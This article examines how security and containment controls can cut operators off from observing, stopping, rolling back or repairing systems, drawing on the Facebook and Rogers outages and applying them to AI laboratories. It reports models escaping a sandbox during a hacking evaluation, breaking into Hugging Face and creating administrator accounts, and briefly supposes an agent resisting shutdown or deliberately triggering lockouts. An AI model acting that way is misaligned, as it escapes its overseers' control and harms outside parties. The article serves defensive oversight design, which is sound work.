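# Safety controls that lock operators out of their own recovery and deployment paths

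## How operators reach the systems they run

A self-lockout happens when a control meant to protect a computer system, or a fault in that control, blocks the people who would have to undo it. Telephone companies and cloud providers have done this. AI laboratories can make the same mistake because they run on the same kind of infrastructure and now strictly restrict their own models, sometimes within hours of an alarm. Understanding how lockouts happen requires knowing roughly how engineers reach the machines they are responsible for.

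Operators mostly reach the systems they run through other software. In *On building scalable control planes*, Van der Merwe (2026) describes an early job at a telecoms company in Cape Town that had about ten servers in a back room. If something broke, an engineer walked over. Van der Merwe then joined EC2, the Amazon service that rents out virtual machines (software imitations of a computer, which run on Amazon's physical servers). In the early years there, the whole office would divide up the list of servers and work in shifts to install a security fix. That method can't scale from a few hundred machines to millions, so engineers now send instructions to software that changes the machines for them. If that software is down or unreachable, they can rarely go to the machines in person.

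### Control plane and data plane

The software that takes those instructions is the control plane, the part of an infrastructure that configures and manages machines. The data plane does the work users see. *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, traces the terms to network routers, where the control plane creates and distributes the rules that the data plane follows to move packets. In a cloud service, launching a virtual machine is a control-plane action, while the running machine belongs to the data plane. At an AI company, the data plane includes the machines on which a model answers questions.

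Van der Merwe compares a control plane to a thermostat. When a customer asks EC2 for a virtual machine, the control plane records in a database that the machine should exist, finds a physical server for it, sets up the software image and the network, and starts it. From then on, the control plane keeps comparing the record with the machine's actual state and correcting any difference. It also tears machines down.

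Control planes have many components, and AWS considers them more likely to fail than data planes. Its engineers therefore require that machines already running keep running when the control plane fails, a property they call static stability. This limits the harm to customers, who can't launch anything new but don't lose what they already have running. The same property is a problem for someone trying to stop an AI agent (a model that takes actions through software tools), because the agent's machine also keeps running and the system that would shut it down is broken. This is an inference from cloud design, not a finding about AI agents.

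AWS's *Static stability* recommends keeping circular dependencies out of services because they can prevent recovery. In a circular dependency, repairing A requires B and repairing B requires A. Van der Merwe says a control plane can't depend on the thing it controls.

### A change on its way to a running model

Suppose an engineer wants to fix a fault in the software around a running model, such as the program that passes the model's requests to outside tools. AI developers don't publish the full route such a fix takes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a generic laboratory based on public documents, and OpenAI has disclosed a fair amount about its own systems. The route below combines these two sources.

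The engineer first logs in through an identity service, which checks who they are and what they may do. The proof of identity they present, such as a password, a hardware key or a digital token, is called a credential. OpenAI's 2024 *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* names Microsoft's Azure Entra ID as the identity service, with a risk check whenever a session starts.

Agents need credentials as well. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, says that agents prove their identity to services and to each other with secret keys or tokens. It recommends giving every agent a separate identity and credentials that expire when the job is done. The same people may well manage logins for both staff and agents. OpenAI's job advertisement for an *Engineering Manager, Identity and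 Access Platform* describes one team that builds the systems governing access across research, engineering and internal platforms, and also works on authorization for agents.

The engineer's laptop then joins the research network through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel, and has to find the right machine on it. People and programs refer to machines by name, and DNS (the Domain Name System) translates those names into numeric addresses. AWS counts answering a DNS query as data-plane work, but in some systems DNS depends on the control plane. OpenAI manages its machines in hundreds of groups, or clusters, with a widely used program called Kubernetes. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, a post-mortem of a December 2024 outage, DNS in those clusters relied on the Kubernetes control plane, and without it services could not find one another.

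Once connected, the engineer submits the fix for code review. In the generic laboratory that Carlucci and colleagues describe, an AI model screens the change for errors, security holes and any mismatch between what it does and its stated purpose. Automated tests check the security-relevant parts. Then a human reviewer approves or rejects the change.

After approval, the engineer merges the fix into the shared code. This triggers the deployment pipeline, a chain of automated steps that prepares the new version and installs it. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, a merge at 2:23 p.m. on the day of the outage triggered the pipeline, and the change reached the clusters between 2:51 and 3:20, 28 to 57 minutes later.

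The pipeline normally sends the new version to the control plane, which installs it on the machines in place of the old version. The model then runs with the fix, and logs and measurements return over the network to the engineer's screen.

### The same route in an emergency

An oversight channel is any path that lets authorized people observe, stop, roll back or change a system. Rolling back means returning it to an earlier version or configuration known to work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for all four: live monitoring of agents, a way to interrupt them mid-task, rollback to known-good behavior, and patches for problems found in the logs.

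Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control inside a laboratory as the lack of much the same powers: people can no longer reliably "constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" what AI does to code, infrastructure, evaluation or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. In their analysis, a stop order that comes too late is unsafe even if every component worked, and the delay can come from a slow decision procedure or a signal stuck in a queue.

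An emergency stop usually starts with an observation. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), as of August 2026 the company's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

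Say one of those people is at home. The responder logs in through the identity service, joins the network, looks up the address of the control plane and orders it to end the job. Code review and the deployment pipeline drop out, which saves a good deal of time. Everything else is the route the engineer took with the fix. (Some organizations also keep break-glass access, an emergency way in that skips normal controls.)

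A rollback depends on the same pipeline and control plane as a deployment. The responder picks the earlier version, the pipeline installs it, and the control plane replaces the running version with it. OpenAI's post-mortem calls reverting a bad change "generally straightforward", but it wasn't in December 2024, because removing the faulty software required the control plane, which that software had overloaded.

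Laboratories differ in the details, but in a typical arrangement the four uses depend on the route like this:

| Step | Observe | Stop | Roll back | Deploy a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login and credentials | needed | needed | needed | needed |
| Network and DNS | needed | needed | needed | needed |
| Code review | not needed | skipped | often shortened | needed |
| Deployment pipeline | not needed | skipped | usually needed | needed |
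| Control plane | needed to see which jobs are running | usually needed | needed | needed |

The top two rows are the most worrying because a fault in the login service or the network can block all four uses at once, including seeing what is going wrong.

### Where containment measures act

A containment measure restricts what an AI system can reach or do. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes the infrastructure an AI system depends on, including networks, as the key to containment. According to the incident checklist in *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security weaknesses of AI agents, responders who suspect that someone has compromised an agent should revoke its credentials, block its outbound traffic, freeze its work queues and take snapshots of its sandboxes.

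OpenAI has had to use nearly all the common measures. In July 2026, several of its models escaped their isolated test environment during an evaluation of their hacking ability and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's response shows where each measure acts on the route.

Sandboxes act on the machines that operators are trying to reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes them as "isolated virtual computers in the cloud" that carry out the actions a model wants to take and limit their effect on the outside world. After the incident, OpenAI required a sandbox for every workload in the affected research environment. A sandbox encloses a particular piece of work, so an engineer whose tools run outside it can in principle still reach in and shut it down.

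Outbound network blocks act on the network step. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that it initially denied all outbound access to workloads in that environment. A total block can also stop traffic that operators need. *Guide to Kubernetes egress network policies*, published by Red Hat, which sells Kubernetes software, recommends starting from a policy that denies all outgoing connections, yet its sample policy leaves open port 53, which DNS uses to look up names. Without that exemption, a program could not look up even the names of services that engineers intend it to use. Similarly, if a machine sends its logs over the blocked network, the people monitoring the agent stop receiving them unless the policy exempts log traffic.

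Revoking a credential blocks its holder at login. OpenAI revoked agents' credentials in early July, after an earlier round of unauthorized activity, and on July 20 its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Revoking an agent's credential affects only that agent if nothing else uses the same credential. But responders who can't tell which credentials an agent has copied may have to revoke all of them, including those used by deployment pipelines and monitoring tools.

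Operators normally halt jobs through the control plane. OpenAI stopped the ongoing hacking evaluation, and on July 25 it stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) on the model mainly responsible. It also paused other work, including two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. The company is building tools to find and halt evaluations by workload type, agent type or task, so that responders can stop them "quickly and conclusively".

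A deployment freeze blocks new releases at the pipeline, or new jobs at the queue, until someone lifts it. OpenAI blocked the hacking evaluation from running anywhere. In mid-August, many workloads for its forthcoming Astra model were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure environments. Because the repair for a fault is also a new version, a freeze that covers the whole pipeline blocks the repair too.

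How far any of these measures reaches beyond the agent depends on where the laboratory puts it. OpenAI's *Principal Software Engineer, Infrastructure Security*, another job advertisement, lists authentication systems, gateways for outbound and inbound traffic, access brokers and key management among the company's foundational services. These are natural places to cut off an agent, but an engineer's own instructions also pass through these kinds of service. Unless the laboratory gives its staff separate copies, a measure placed on a shared service restrains the operator as well as the agent, and the operator may need that service to lift the measure. The laboratory therefore needs a way to cut off an agent there and still observe, stop, roll back and repair its own systems.

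## What counts as a self-lockout

Locking the keys in the car is an everyday self-lockout, because the key that opens the door is inside. *Tracking and Controlling Microservice Dependencies*, an article that draws on work at Google, uses this example and adds a coffee shop where customers must log in to the Wi-Fi through an outside website, which they can't reach without Wi-Fi. According to the article, such circular dependencies do the most harm when they involve the tools that engineers need to reach a system and change it. Engineers may then know how to fix the problem but be unable to do it.

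### Paths from the operator to the repair

To define a self-lockout exactly, it helps to treat the infrastructure as a graph. Each component (such as a laptop, login service, firewall or control plane) is a dot, and arrows show what it needs to work. A path is one complete way for an operator to carry out an action, such as stopping a job. It includes everything the action relies on, even components the command never passes through. For example, an engineer's command to a firewall doesn't pass through the login service, but the firewall accepts it only after the login service has authenticated the engineer.

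Call D the set of components that a control disables, whether on purpose or by breaking. The control severs a channel when every path from the operator to the action includes at least one member of D. If P(a) is the set of paths to an action a, then:

a is severed when p ∩ D ≠ ∅ for every path p in P(a)

A safety control causes a self-lockout if it blocks operators from every action that would undo it. There are often several such actions. For example, engineers might be able to fix a bad firewall rule by deleting it, restoring yesterday's rules or restarting the firewall from a clean copy. They are locked out only if they can't do any of these.

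P(a) must also be limited to paths that operators can complete in time to prevent the harm. Otherwise almost nothing would count as a lockout, because a company can nearly always rebuild its systems from scratch given a few months.

Suppose an AI agent starts sending data to an unknown server, and a responder blocks all outbound traffic from the research network. The block cuts off the agent, but the laboratory's login service runs inside the same network and checks every credential with an identity provider outside it. Two hours later, the responders want to lift the block. To do that they have to log in to the firewall, which depends on the login service, and nobody can log in, including the person who set the block, because the login service depends on the outbound link, the only component in D.

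A responder who had stayed logged in could still have lifted the control until their session expired, because an open session needs no new check. A lockout can therefore begin well after the control takes effect, and the control may look harmless in the meantime.

Every self-lockout contains a circular dependency. In the example, lifting the block requires the outbound link, and restoring the link requires lifting the block. But a circular dependency isn't always a lockout, since operators may have another way around the loop. *Tracking and Controlling Microservice Dependencies* explains how to find loops automatically by recording which services call which and running a standard algorithm on the resulting graph. The loop in the example probably wouldn't appear in that graph, because a firewall rule isn't a call between services.

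### Why a second path may not help

The obvious remedy is a second way in. If the two paths are independent, the chance that both are down is the product of their failure rates, as AWS's *Availability* explains. Two such paths that are each down 1% of the time are both down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

Now suppose both paths need one login service, which fails 0.1% of the time. Operators get in only if the login service works and at least one of the paths works:

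chance of no access = 1 − (1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0011

That is 0.11%, eleven times worse. The same arithmetic shows which improvements are worth making:

| Arrangement | No access | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent paths | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| Two paths that share a login service | 0.11% | 9.6 hours |
| Three paths that share a login service | 0.10% | 8.8 hours |
| Two paths, only one of which uses the login service | 0.011% | 58 minutes |

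Adding a third path that uses the same login service gains almost nothing, but moving one existing path off that service recovers nearly all of the loss.

AWS's *Availability with dependencies* warns that calculations of this kind give only a rough order of magnitude, because the failure rates are estimates. A bigger problem for containment is that the figures assume faults arrive at random, whereas a responder who blocks the network may take down the login service just when staff need it. While the block lasts, the login service's failure rate is 100%, and both paths fail together.

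Nuclear engineers have studied this since the 1970s as common-cause failure, in which one shared cause disables several backups. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers it a significant reason why safety systems are unavailable. According to the NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, plant owners have often cited successful tests of the remaining equipment as evidence that a failure was isolated. The NRC doesn't accept such tests as evidence that the shared cause is absent. Likewise, an emergency console that works during normal operation may still depend on the login service.

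Two paths are also likely to share a login service. *The Dependency Black Hole* (Zabardast, Paudel and Gonzalez-Huerta, 2026) maps the dependencies among the 267 services that make up one company's product. Most services had only a few dependencies, but a small core, which included identity and access services, had attracted far more. New services tended to connect to that core early on. The study covers a single anonymous company, but other companies have the same reason to share a login service, since reusing one is easier than building another.

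### Five mechanisms

A control can end up severing its own repair in at least five ways.

1. Shared dependency. The control disables something that both the agent and the operators use. Say a responder revokes an agent's access key, and the deployment pipeline turns out to use the same key.

2. Overload of the control plane. Say a new monitoring tool asks the control plane about every job every second, and the command to remove the tool has to wait behind its requests. OpenAI's December 2024 outage was of this kind. A blog post on it, Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up*, borrows a line from James Mickens: "I have no tools because I've destroyed my tools with my tools".

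3. A gate that also applies to the fix. Say a laboratory freezes all software releases after an incident, then finds that the switch for ending the freeze has a bug, which only a new release can correct.

4. An automatic reaction that fires everywhere at once. Say a detector mistakes a routine update for an intrusion and disconnects 5,000 machines within a second, including the one that runs the reconnect command. Engineers usually make a change on a few machines first, so that a mistake leaves the others reachable. A defensive reaction may skip that precaution because a real intruder would benefit from the delay.

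5. Hardening that slows physical access. Say an engineer drives to the data center to reset a firewall by hand and spends four hours getting past locked cages and a rule that two people must be present. The locks are there to stop thieves, but if the agent does its damage in one hour, they have also removed the operators' last path. During Facebook's 2021 outage, SC Media reported, staff badges stopped working.

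Kubernetes, which OpenAI uses to manage its clusters, lets operators install admission webhooks, which inspect requests to create or change something and can refuse them. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes a webhook that can lock itself out because it admits only programs with a certain label, and its own program doesn't have that label. The webhook works until the machine it runs on becomes unhealthy. Kubernetes then tries to move it to another machine, and the webhook rejects its own replacement. If two webhooks check each other's programs and both go down, neither can start again.

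Kubernetes never applies webhooks to requests that change the webhooks' own configuration. Otherwise, according to Red Hat's interface documentation, a cluster could reach a state from which it couldn't recover without disabling the whole mechanism. The exemption lets operators recover, but it also lets anyone with enough privileges delete a critical policy, by accident or on purpose, as the Kubernetes design proposal *KEP-5793* points out. *KEP-5793* proposes letting operators keep policies in files that nobody can change through the normal interface. This protects the policies better, but an operator who writes a bad one then needs access to the files to remove it.

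The same proposal covers webhooks that intercept login and permission checks and "can wedge a cluster out of its own auth path". From version 1.37, Kubernetes exempts those checks from webhooks by default.

### Hard and soft dependencies

An arrow in the graph can cause a lockout only if it represents a hard dependency, meaning one that the system can't function without. A system can tolerate the loss of a soft dependency, at least for a while.

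Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking program Jira, used this distinction in a four-year effort to untangle its own infrastructure. It runs more than 2,000 services, and its in-house system, Micros, installs and manages most of them. In 2021 one of these was Artifactory, which stores packaged software ready for installation. Micros installed Artifactory but needed Artifactory to install anything. If both had gone down, for example because an outside login provider had failed, Atlassian could not have restored either.

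Its engineers asked hundreds of service owners what their services needed to deploy and to run. They classed networking and authentication as hard dependencies, and logging, metrics and alerting as soft. They concentrated on loops of hard dependencies, since soft ones slow a recovery but don't prevent it. These loops were too numerous and complex to tackle one by one, so the team planned for the worst case, a restart of the entire platform. In March 2023 the team spent eight hours talking through such a restart with 40 representatives of 26 teams, covering 6.5 simulated days.

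Drills had already shown that Atlassian's networking team couldn't rebuild the company's network or DNS, because the code for doing so was stored in systems that ran on top of the network. Atlassian now sorts its infrastructure into numbered layers and allows a component to have hard dependencies only on lower ones. The network was at layer 4 but depended on code at layers 17 and 36.

To enforce the rule, Atlassian copied critical code and packages to basic AWS services near the bottom of the stack. Engineers use the copies of the code every day, so they can expect them to work in an emergency. Atlassian also spent six months moving Artifactory from Micros to Kubernetes. It built a simpler deployment tool for its most important services and finished moving Micros itself to that tool in July 2025. Atlassian says the program removed hundreds of circular dependencies.

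The hundreds of loops at one company suggest that loops are normal in large infrastructure, but they don't show how often loops lock anyone out. Atlassian's account describes no outage that a loop caused, and the loop between Micros and Artifactory would have mattered only if both had failed at once.

Other companies report similar problems. @Scale's *Untangling Dependencies @ Scale* describes infrastructure that had grown fourfold in five years. Incidents triggered by dependencies took twice as long to bring under control as others, and circular dependencies put many recovery efforts at risk. *Circular Dependencies Considered Harmful* (2021) describes loops that Google found through disaster testing. In one test, losing the authentication servers locked staff out of their workstations. In another, the server that configured alerts went offline, so nobody could redirect alerts. These are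 ordinary infrastructure companies, and the claim that AI laboratories have as many loops is an inference from the similar software they run.

Loops also come back after engineers have removed them. GitHub keeps its own source code on GitHub, so it once needed a working GitHub to repair GitHub. It now maintains a separate copy. But a repair script can restore the loop by downloading a tool from GitHub, by calling another internal service that does, or by running a local tool that first checks GitHub for updates. That check is a soft dependency if the tool continues without an answer, and a hard one if the tool waits forever and the repair never finishes. GitHub says that many such dependencies go unnoticed until an incident occurs.

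Whether a dependency is hard also depends on the action. Atlassian can class logging as soft because its products work without it, but logging is a hard dependency for someone trying to observe an AI agent through its logs. Atlassian still built an emergency log stream, because engineers repairing the lowest layers would otherwise have had no logs to work from.

### Failures that look similar

In an ordinary outage, users lose a service but engineers can still get in and repair it. A self-lockout can happen without an outage. Cloud services usually keep running when their control plane fails, so customers may notice nothing even though the operators can no longer change or stop anything. Facebook in 2021 and Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, in 2022 each had an outage and a lockout at the same time.

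A lost password isn't a self-lockout either, because the control didn't cause the loss. But it is a self-lockout if the password is stored in a digital vault that opens only through the broken login service.

If an outside attacker locks administrators out by changing their credentials, it isn't a self-lockout. The distinction affects recovery because an attacker may look for a spare access path and close it, whereas in a self-lockout nobody is working against the operators, so a spare path will probably stay open. A company can still lock itself out while responding to an attack, for instance if it revokes every credential and then can't log in to issue new ones.

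In a self-lockout, an AI system keeps running because the stop order never reaches it, and the system may do nothing unusual. A system that resists shutdown evades the order or interferes with it. In either case, a responder could see that a stop order was sent and the job is still running, and would need to find out why. An agent could also cause a self-lockout by deliberately setting off an automatic control that locks out the staff, who would then have to deal with a hostile agent as well.

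### Hard cases

Operators may be able to stop an agent but unable to deploy anything. Whether this is a self-lockout depends on what it takes to undo the control that blocks deployment. A deployment freeze is working as intended if an authorized person can end it with a working switch. But the operators are locked out if a faulty gate rejects every release and the repair for the gate is itself a release. Losing the power to deploy is much less dangerous than losing the power to stop the agent, so a description of a lockout should specify which of the four powers (observing, stopping, rolling back and deploying) the operators have lost.

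Sometimes access returns after a few hours, because an overloaded system recovers or someone reaches the machine in person. This still counts as a self-lockout if the delay mattered. OpenAI allows its responders 30 minutes for a serious alarm, so a path that takes three hours is too slow to be usable. The same delay would only be a nuisance for a fault in a training job that can safely wait until Monday.

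The hardest case is a lockout that someone intended. A bank vault with a time lock won't open before morning even for the manager, which makes it pointless to threaten the manager at night. Designers who don't fully trust insiders can build similar limits into computer systems. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers Apple uses to handle some AI requests from customers' devices. Apple requires that its own reliability staff have no privileged way around the privacy protections, even when fixing a severe outage.

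Apple's rule isn't a self-lockout as long as staff can still shut down, repair and replace the servers. It only stops them from bypassing the privacy protections, which Apple never meant to allow. If the protections broke in a way that only privileged access could repair, that would be a self-lockout even though a deliberate design choice caused it, because the definition covers intended lockouts too. Intent matters when judging whether the lockout was a mistake, since someone may reasonably decide that the protection is worth the risk.

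AWS requires customers to choose explicitly if they want to give up the power to change an encryption key's policy. Its key management service stores each key with a policy that lists who may use the key and who may change the policy. According to AWS's *PutKeyPolicy*, the service rejects a new policy unless it lets the person making the change alter the policy again later. Customers who want to give up that power can turn off the check with a setting called BypassPolicyLockoutSafetyCheck. The check covers only what the policy permits, not whether the person will be able to log in.

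## Management networks that failed with the network they managed

Engineers with permission to change a system still need a working connection to it. They often connect in-band, meaning that their commands travel over the same network as the users' traffic. If that network fails, they can't connect to repair it. Out-of-band access is a management path that doesn't rely on the network or services it helps to repair. A common form is a small, separate network connected to each router's console port, which accepts typed commands even when the router has stopped passing traffic.

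When Facebook's network went down in 2021, engineers also lost the out-of-band access they needed to repair it. The same happened with Rogers' management network in 2022. Neither outage involved an AI system, but both show in detail the unexpected dependencies a backup path can have.

### Facebook, October 4, 2021

Facebook's data centers exchange traffic over a backbone, a private network with tens of thousands of miles of fiber-optic cable. Smaller facilities connect the backbone to the public internet. When someone opens the app, the request goes to the nearest small facility and then over the backbone to a large data center, which sends back the feed. Engineers often take part of the backbone offline to repair a fiber line or update a router.

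During a routine job, a command meant to assess the available capacity of Facebook's backbone took down every connection in it, according to the post-mortem the company published the next day. An audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug in the tool let it through. Every data center lost contact with the others and with the internet. The outage began at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern time and ended that evening, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

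The loss of the backbone then took out Facebook's DNS, whose servers were in the smaller facilities. Other networks learned how to reach these servers through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to announce the addresses they can deliver traffic to. Facebook had programmed the servers to withdraw their announcements whenever they couldn't reach the data centers, since that suggests an unhealthy connection. This makes sense when one facility has a problem and others can take over. But with the whole backbone down, every facility withdrew its announcements. The DNS servers were still running, but nobody could reach them, so the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook.

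Engineers couldn't reach the data centers in the normal way because the networks there were down, and the loss of DNS had broken many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. Out-of-band access was also down, which locked them out. The post-mortem doesn't explain why out-of-band access failed. It may have depended on the backbone or on DNS, but that is a guess.

Facebook therefore sent engineers to the data centers. The buildings are hard to get into, and the routers are hard to modify even with physical access. Activating the procedures that let people in and allowed them to work on the equipment took extra time. The engineers could confirm the cause and restore the backbone only after that.

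The badge failure that SC Media reported may have added to the delay. Krebs on Security (2021), a security news site, traces the story to Sheera Frenkel of *The New York Times*, who heard from employees that their badges no longer opened Facebook's buildings. Facebook's post-mortem attributes the delay to the security procedures and doesn't mention badges, so the evidence for the badge failure comes from press reports.

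Power use at individual data centers had fallen by tens of megawatts during the outage, and a sudden return of traffic once the backbone was restored could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Engineers brought services back gradually, without another system-wide failure. They had practiced this in what Facebook calls "storm" drills, in which it takes a service, a data center or a whole region offline on purpose. But no drill had simulated the loss of the global backbone, so Facebook had not practiced getting into its data centers without it.

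The audit tool is the only safeguard known to have malfunctioned, and the outage would not have happened if it had worked. The DNS check, the locked buildings and the tamper-resistant routers all worked as intended, but they slowed recovery. A company that looks only for broken safeguards would repair the audit tool and miss the other three.

Both controls depend on something else still working. Withdrawing a DNS server is harmless if another one can answer, and slow entry to a building is harmless if engineers can do the urgent work remotely. The DNS withdrawal was also an automatic reaction that fired everywhere at once. It is hard to judge how much time it added, since the data centers would have been unreachable even with working DNS.

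### Rogers, July 8, 2022

Rogers carried its mobile, home internet, landline and television traffic through a single group of central routers, its core network. When the core failed, more than 12 million customers lost service in an outage that lasted 26 hours. Canada's telecoms regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), commissioned an outside review, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024). The review relies mainly on what Rogers told the reviewers, and the public version has many redactions, but it is still quite critical of the company.

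Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. While cleaning up the configuration of the distribution routers, which sit between customers' connections and the core, staff deleted a filter that limited the routes (directions for reaching other networks) these routers passed to the core. Without the filter, the distribution routers sent far more routes than the core routers could process, and the core routers crashed within minutes. A cap on the number of routes the core would accept could have prevented the crash, but Rogers hadn't set one.

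Rogers had rated the upgrade as high-risk, but its risk algorithm lowered the rating after earlier changes succeeded, first to medium and then to low by the time staff deleted the filter. At that rating, the change needed no laboratory test, extra scrutiny or higher-level approval. Xona considers this contrary to industry norms for changes to routing filters. The success of the first five changes was also poor evidence about the sixth, because it altered something else.

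The management network ran over the same core, so the crash cut off anyone trying to reach the routers remotely. The network operations center, from which staff monitor and run the network, had no backup link through another provider. Most employees also used Rogers for their phones and home internet, which made it hard even to assemble a team. The main events, with times from Xona's review, were:

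| Time (Eastern) | Since the deletion | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 4:43 a.m. | 0 | Staff delete the filter |
| 4:45 a.m. | 2 minutes | The core begins to fail |
| 5:30 a.m. | 47 minutes | The incident manager starts a conference call |
| 6:00 a.m. | 1 hour 17 minutes | The technology chief tells two rival carriers, Bell and TELUS, and warns them of possible cyberattacks |
| About 7 a.m. | About 2 hours | Staff reach the operations center |
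| 8:39 a.m. | 3 hours 56 minutes | Rogers notifies the companies that run the 9-1-1 emergency network |
| About 9:40 a.m. | Almost 5 hours | Rogers sends other carriers' SIM cards to its remote sites |
| About 7 p.m. | About 14 hours | Engineers identify the cause |
| 7 a.m. the next day | 26 hours 17 minutes | The outage ends |

More than half the outage had passed before anyone knew the cause. Staff didn't initially have the error logs from the crashed routers. They had also made several changes that night, suspected two of them, and found it hard to decide which one to undo. They concentrated at first on the core routers, where the damage was, although the fault lay in the distribution routers. Once they knew the cause, the restoration was orderly. Having learned from an outage in 2021, Rogers limited how fast phones could reconnect so that millions of them wouldn't overload the network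 again.

Rogers gave its own account of the outage in a letter to the CRTC, which is attached to *Witness Statement of Ron McKenzie* (McKenzie, 2022), a sworn statement by the company's technology chief. Rogers agrees that staff had to travel to central locations to reach the management network and that this delayed the diagnosis. It also says that staff could communicate in the early hours because of emergency SIM cards, which it had agreed in 2015 to swap with Bell and TELUS. Xona found that there were too few of these cards. Xona's account is more convincing, since Rogers was still sending cards out almost five hours into the outage.

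The same letter describes two less obvious dependencies. Bell and TELUS offered to help, but Rogers couldn't move its customers onto their networks without its subscriber databases, which the outage had made unreachable. The rival networks probably couldn't have handled the extra load of more than 10 million users anyway. The crisis team also needed another way into social media accounts whose second login step used a device on the Rogers network. Rogers posted its first public message more than four hours after the filter was deleted, though the letter doesn't attribute the delay to the login step.

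Rogers staff were locked out because the management network shared the core network. Rogers had deleted one safeguard, the filter, and had never set up another, the cap on routes. Its audit of the change also missed the mistake. At Facebook, by contrast, the main obstacle was a safeguard that worked as designed.

### What Rogers changed

Rogers has since set limits on its routers to stop a flood of routes. It has also built a management network with its own core, distribution and access layers. Other providers now supply backup links to the operations center and other critical sites, and these links reach the equipment that connects to the routers' consoles. Everyone on the incident and crisis teams has a SIM card from another carrier. A new risk algorithm would have rated deleting the filter as high-risk.

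Another remedy is automatic rollback, which Rogers had only partly implemented at the time of the review. A router with this feature returns to its previous configuration unless the engineer confirms the change within a set time. If the change cuts the engineer off, no confirmation arrives and the router undoes the change. This is an attractive defense against lockouts because the repair doesn't need a path from the operator. Xona says it's unclear whether automatic rollback would have helped with the distribution routers in 2022.

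Rogers also decided to give its wireless and wireline services separate cores, at a cost of $261 million. This should keep a single fault from taking down both, but it doesn't by itself give engineers a way to reach a core that has failed.

*Telecom* (Morin, 2024), a letter from the CRTC's secretary general, says that by July 2024 Rogers had told the regulator it had implemented all the measures. Rogers repeated this in July 2025. That December, another letter titled *Telecom* (Baggley, 2025), from CRTC staff, noted that work to strengthen the core would continue in 2026 and asked for another report. Rogers filed it on July 10, 2026. The report's entry in *General Information*, the CRTC's public index of the case, states that the measures continue to work but gives no completion date for separating the cores. These are Rogers's own assurances, and Xona warned that the effectiveness of some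 improvements would become clear only in use.

The regulator is considering rules for the whole industry. In a consultation notice, the CRTC (2025) asked which measures should be mandatory from a long list that includes a separate management network, backup links from other companies and out-of-band access to all core equipment "where appropriate". The consultation was still open in May 2026, when Omar (2026) asked carriers in another staff letter, *Telecom*, whether they use or plan to use satellites for out-of-band management.

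### What a separate path must be separate from

Network engineers call exposure to a common-cause failure "fate-sharing". Rogers used the term when describing its new wireless and wireline cores, promising no fate-sharing in routing, access networks, data centers or security infrastructure, according to MobileSyrup, a Canadian technology news site. That list is about services to customers. An out-of-band path also has to carry a person's instructions, so it depends on more things, including whether that person can be reached.

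If a network fails while an engineer is at home, someone has to call them. At Rogers, that call would probably have gone over the network that had just failed. A phone on another carrier solves this, but only if the engineer already has it. An AI laboratory has a similar problem if its staff coordinate through a chat service that relies on the company's own login service, because an emergency block on logins also stops them from using the chat.

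The engineer then needs a physical connection to the broken equipment. Neither outage involved a cut cable. Rogers had a fully redundant core, with several transport routes across Canada, according to McKenzie. The extra routes didn't help because the core routers they connected all received the same flood. An out-of-band path needs its own cables in case construction or a storm damages the main ones. It also needs its own routing, because one bad configuration can take it down if it relies on the main routers to direct its traffic.

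Even fully separate equipment can fail at the same time if engineers make the same mistake on both sides. Xona points out that separate cores help only if Rogers avoids simultaneous upgrades that affect both in the same way. The same applies to a management network, so it would be sensible never to change it on the same night as the network it manages. Rogers was also considering having each core back up the other. That would help customers if one core failed, but it would reconnect the two, and Xona warns that it requires careful design.

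Next, the engineer has to find the right machine. At Facebook, the tools for this looked up names in a DNS that no longer answered. An out-of-band path therefore needs its own name service or a current list of IP addresses, stored somewhere engineers can open without DNS.

Staff who can reach the core routers still have to log in. Rogers's staff lost the VPN that led to those routers, and a second login step that depends on a company phone can fail in the same way. The CRTC's list recommends both an out-of-band path to core network equipment and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone) for access to it. Both are good advice, but if the code arrives over the carrier's own mobile network, an outage of that network also prevents staff from logging in through the out-of-band path.

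If all remote access fails, an engineer has to go to the site. The recovery path then includes the drive and any gates, doors and badge readers. A badge reader that checks every card with a central server may refuse everyone when the network is down, depending on what it was designed to do when the server doesn't respond. The CRTC's list includes planning for the loss of physical access to operations centers and other sites. Xona also recommends basing staff near critical remote sites.

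Even a fully separate backup can fail to take over. During the Rogers outage, the radio network that phones connect to kept running while the core behind it was down. As a result, many customers' phones didn't switch to another carrier for 9-1-1 calls, although Bell and TELUS had working networks and some newer phones did switch. An out-of-band path that starts automatically when the main network appears to be down could have the same weakness if the main network is only partly down, so engineers should also be able to select it by hand.

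An AI laboratory can check its own emergency path in the same way, by tracing it from a responder's phone to the machine that lifts a block. It has to repeat the check for each containment measure it might use, because a path that works during a network block may still need a credential that another measure would revoke.

### Whether hardening is worth a slower recovery

At the end of Facebook's post-mortem, Santosh Janardhan, the company's vice president of infrastructure, writes that years of work to keep intruders out slowed the recovery from Facebook's own mistake. He thinks much better day-to-day security is worth a slower recovery from "a hopefully rare event".

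The argument can be written as a comparison. Hardening is worth the delay if:

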